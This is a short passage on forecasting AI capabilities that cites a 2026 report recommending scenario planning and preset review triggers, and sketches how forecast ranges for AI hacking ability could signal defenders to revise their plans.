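In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts in a similar way for AI that can do most valuable work. They suggest planning for serious cases even when they are unlikely, much as defence planners do, and deciding in advance which observations would make planners reconsider. They also call for monitoring that can detect sudden jumps instead of only extending trends.

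For hacking, the range around the forecast could supply such a trigger. A defender could review the plans when a new model passes a level that it had a one-in-ten chance of passing under the forecast, and switch to a faster trend if the next model also passes its own one-in-ten level. If the forecast was sound and its errors were independent, two models in a row would pass these levels by chance only 1% of the time. In practice, false alarms would be somewhat more common, because a model that beats the forecast tends to be followed by another that does.
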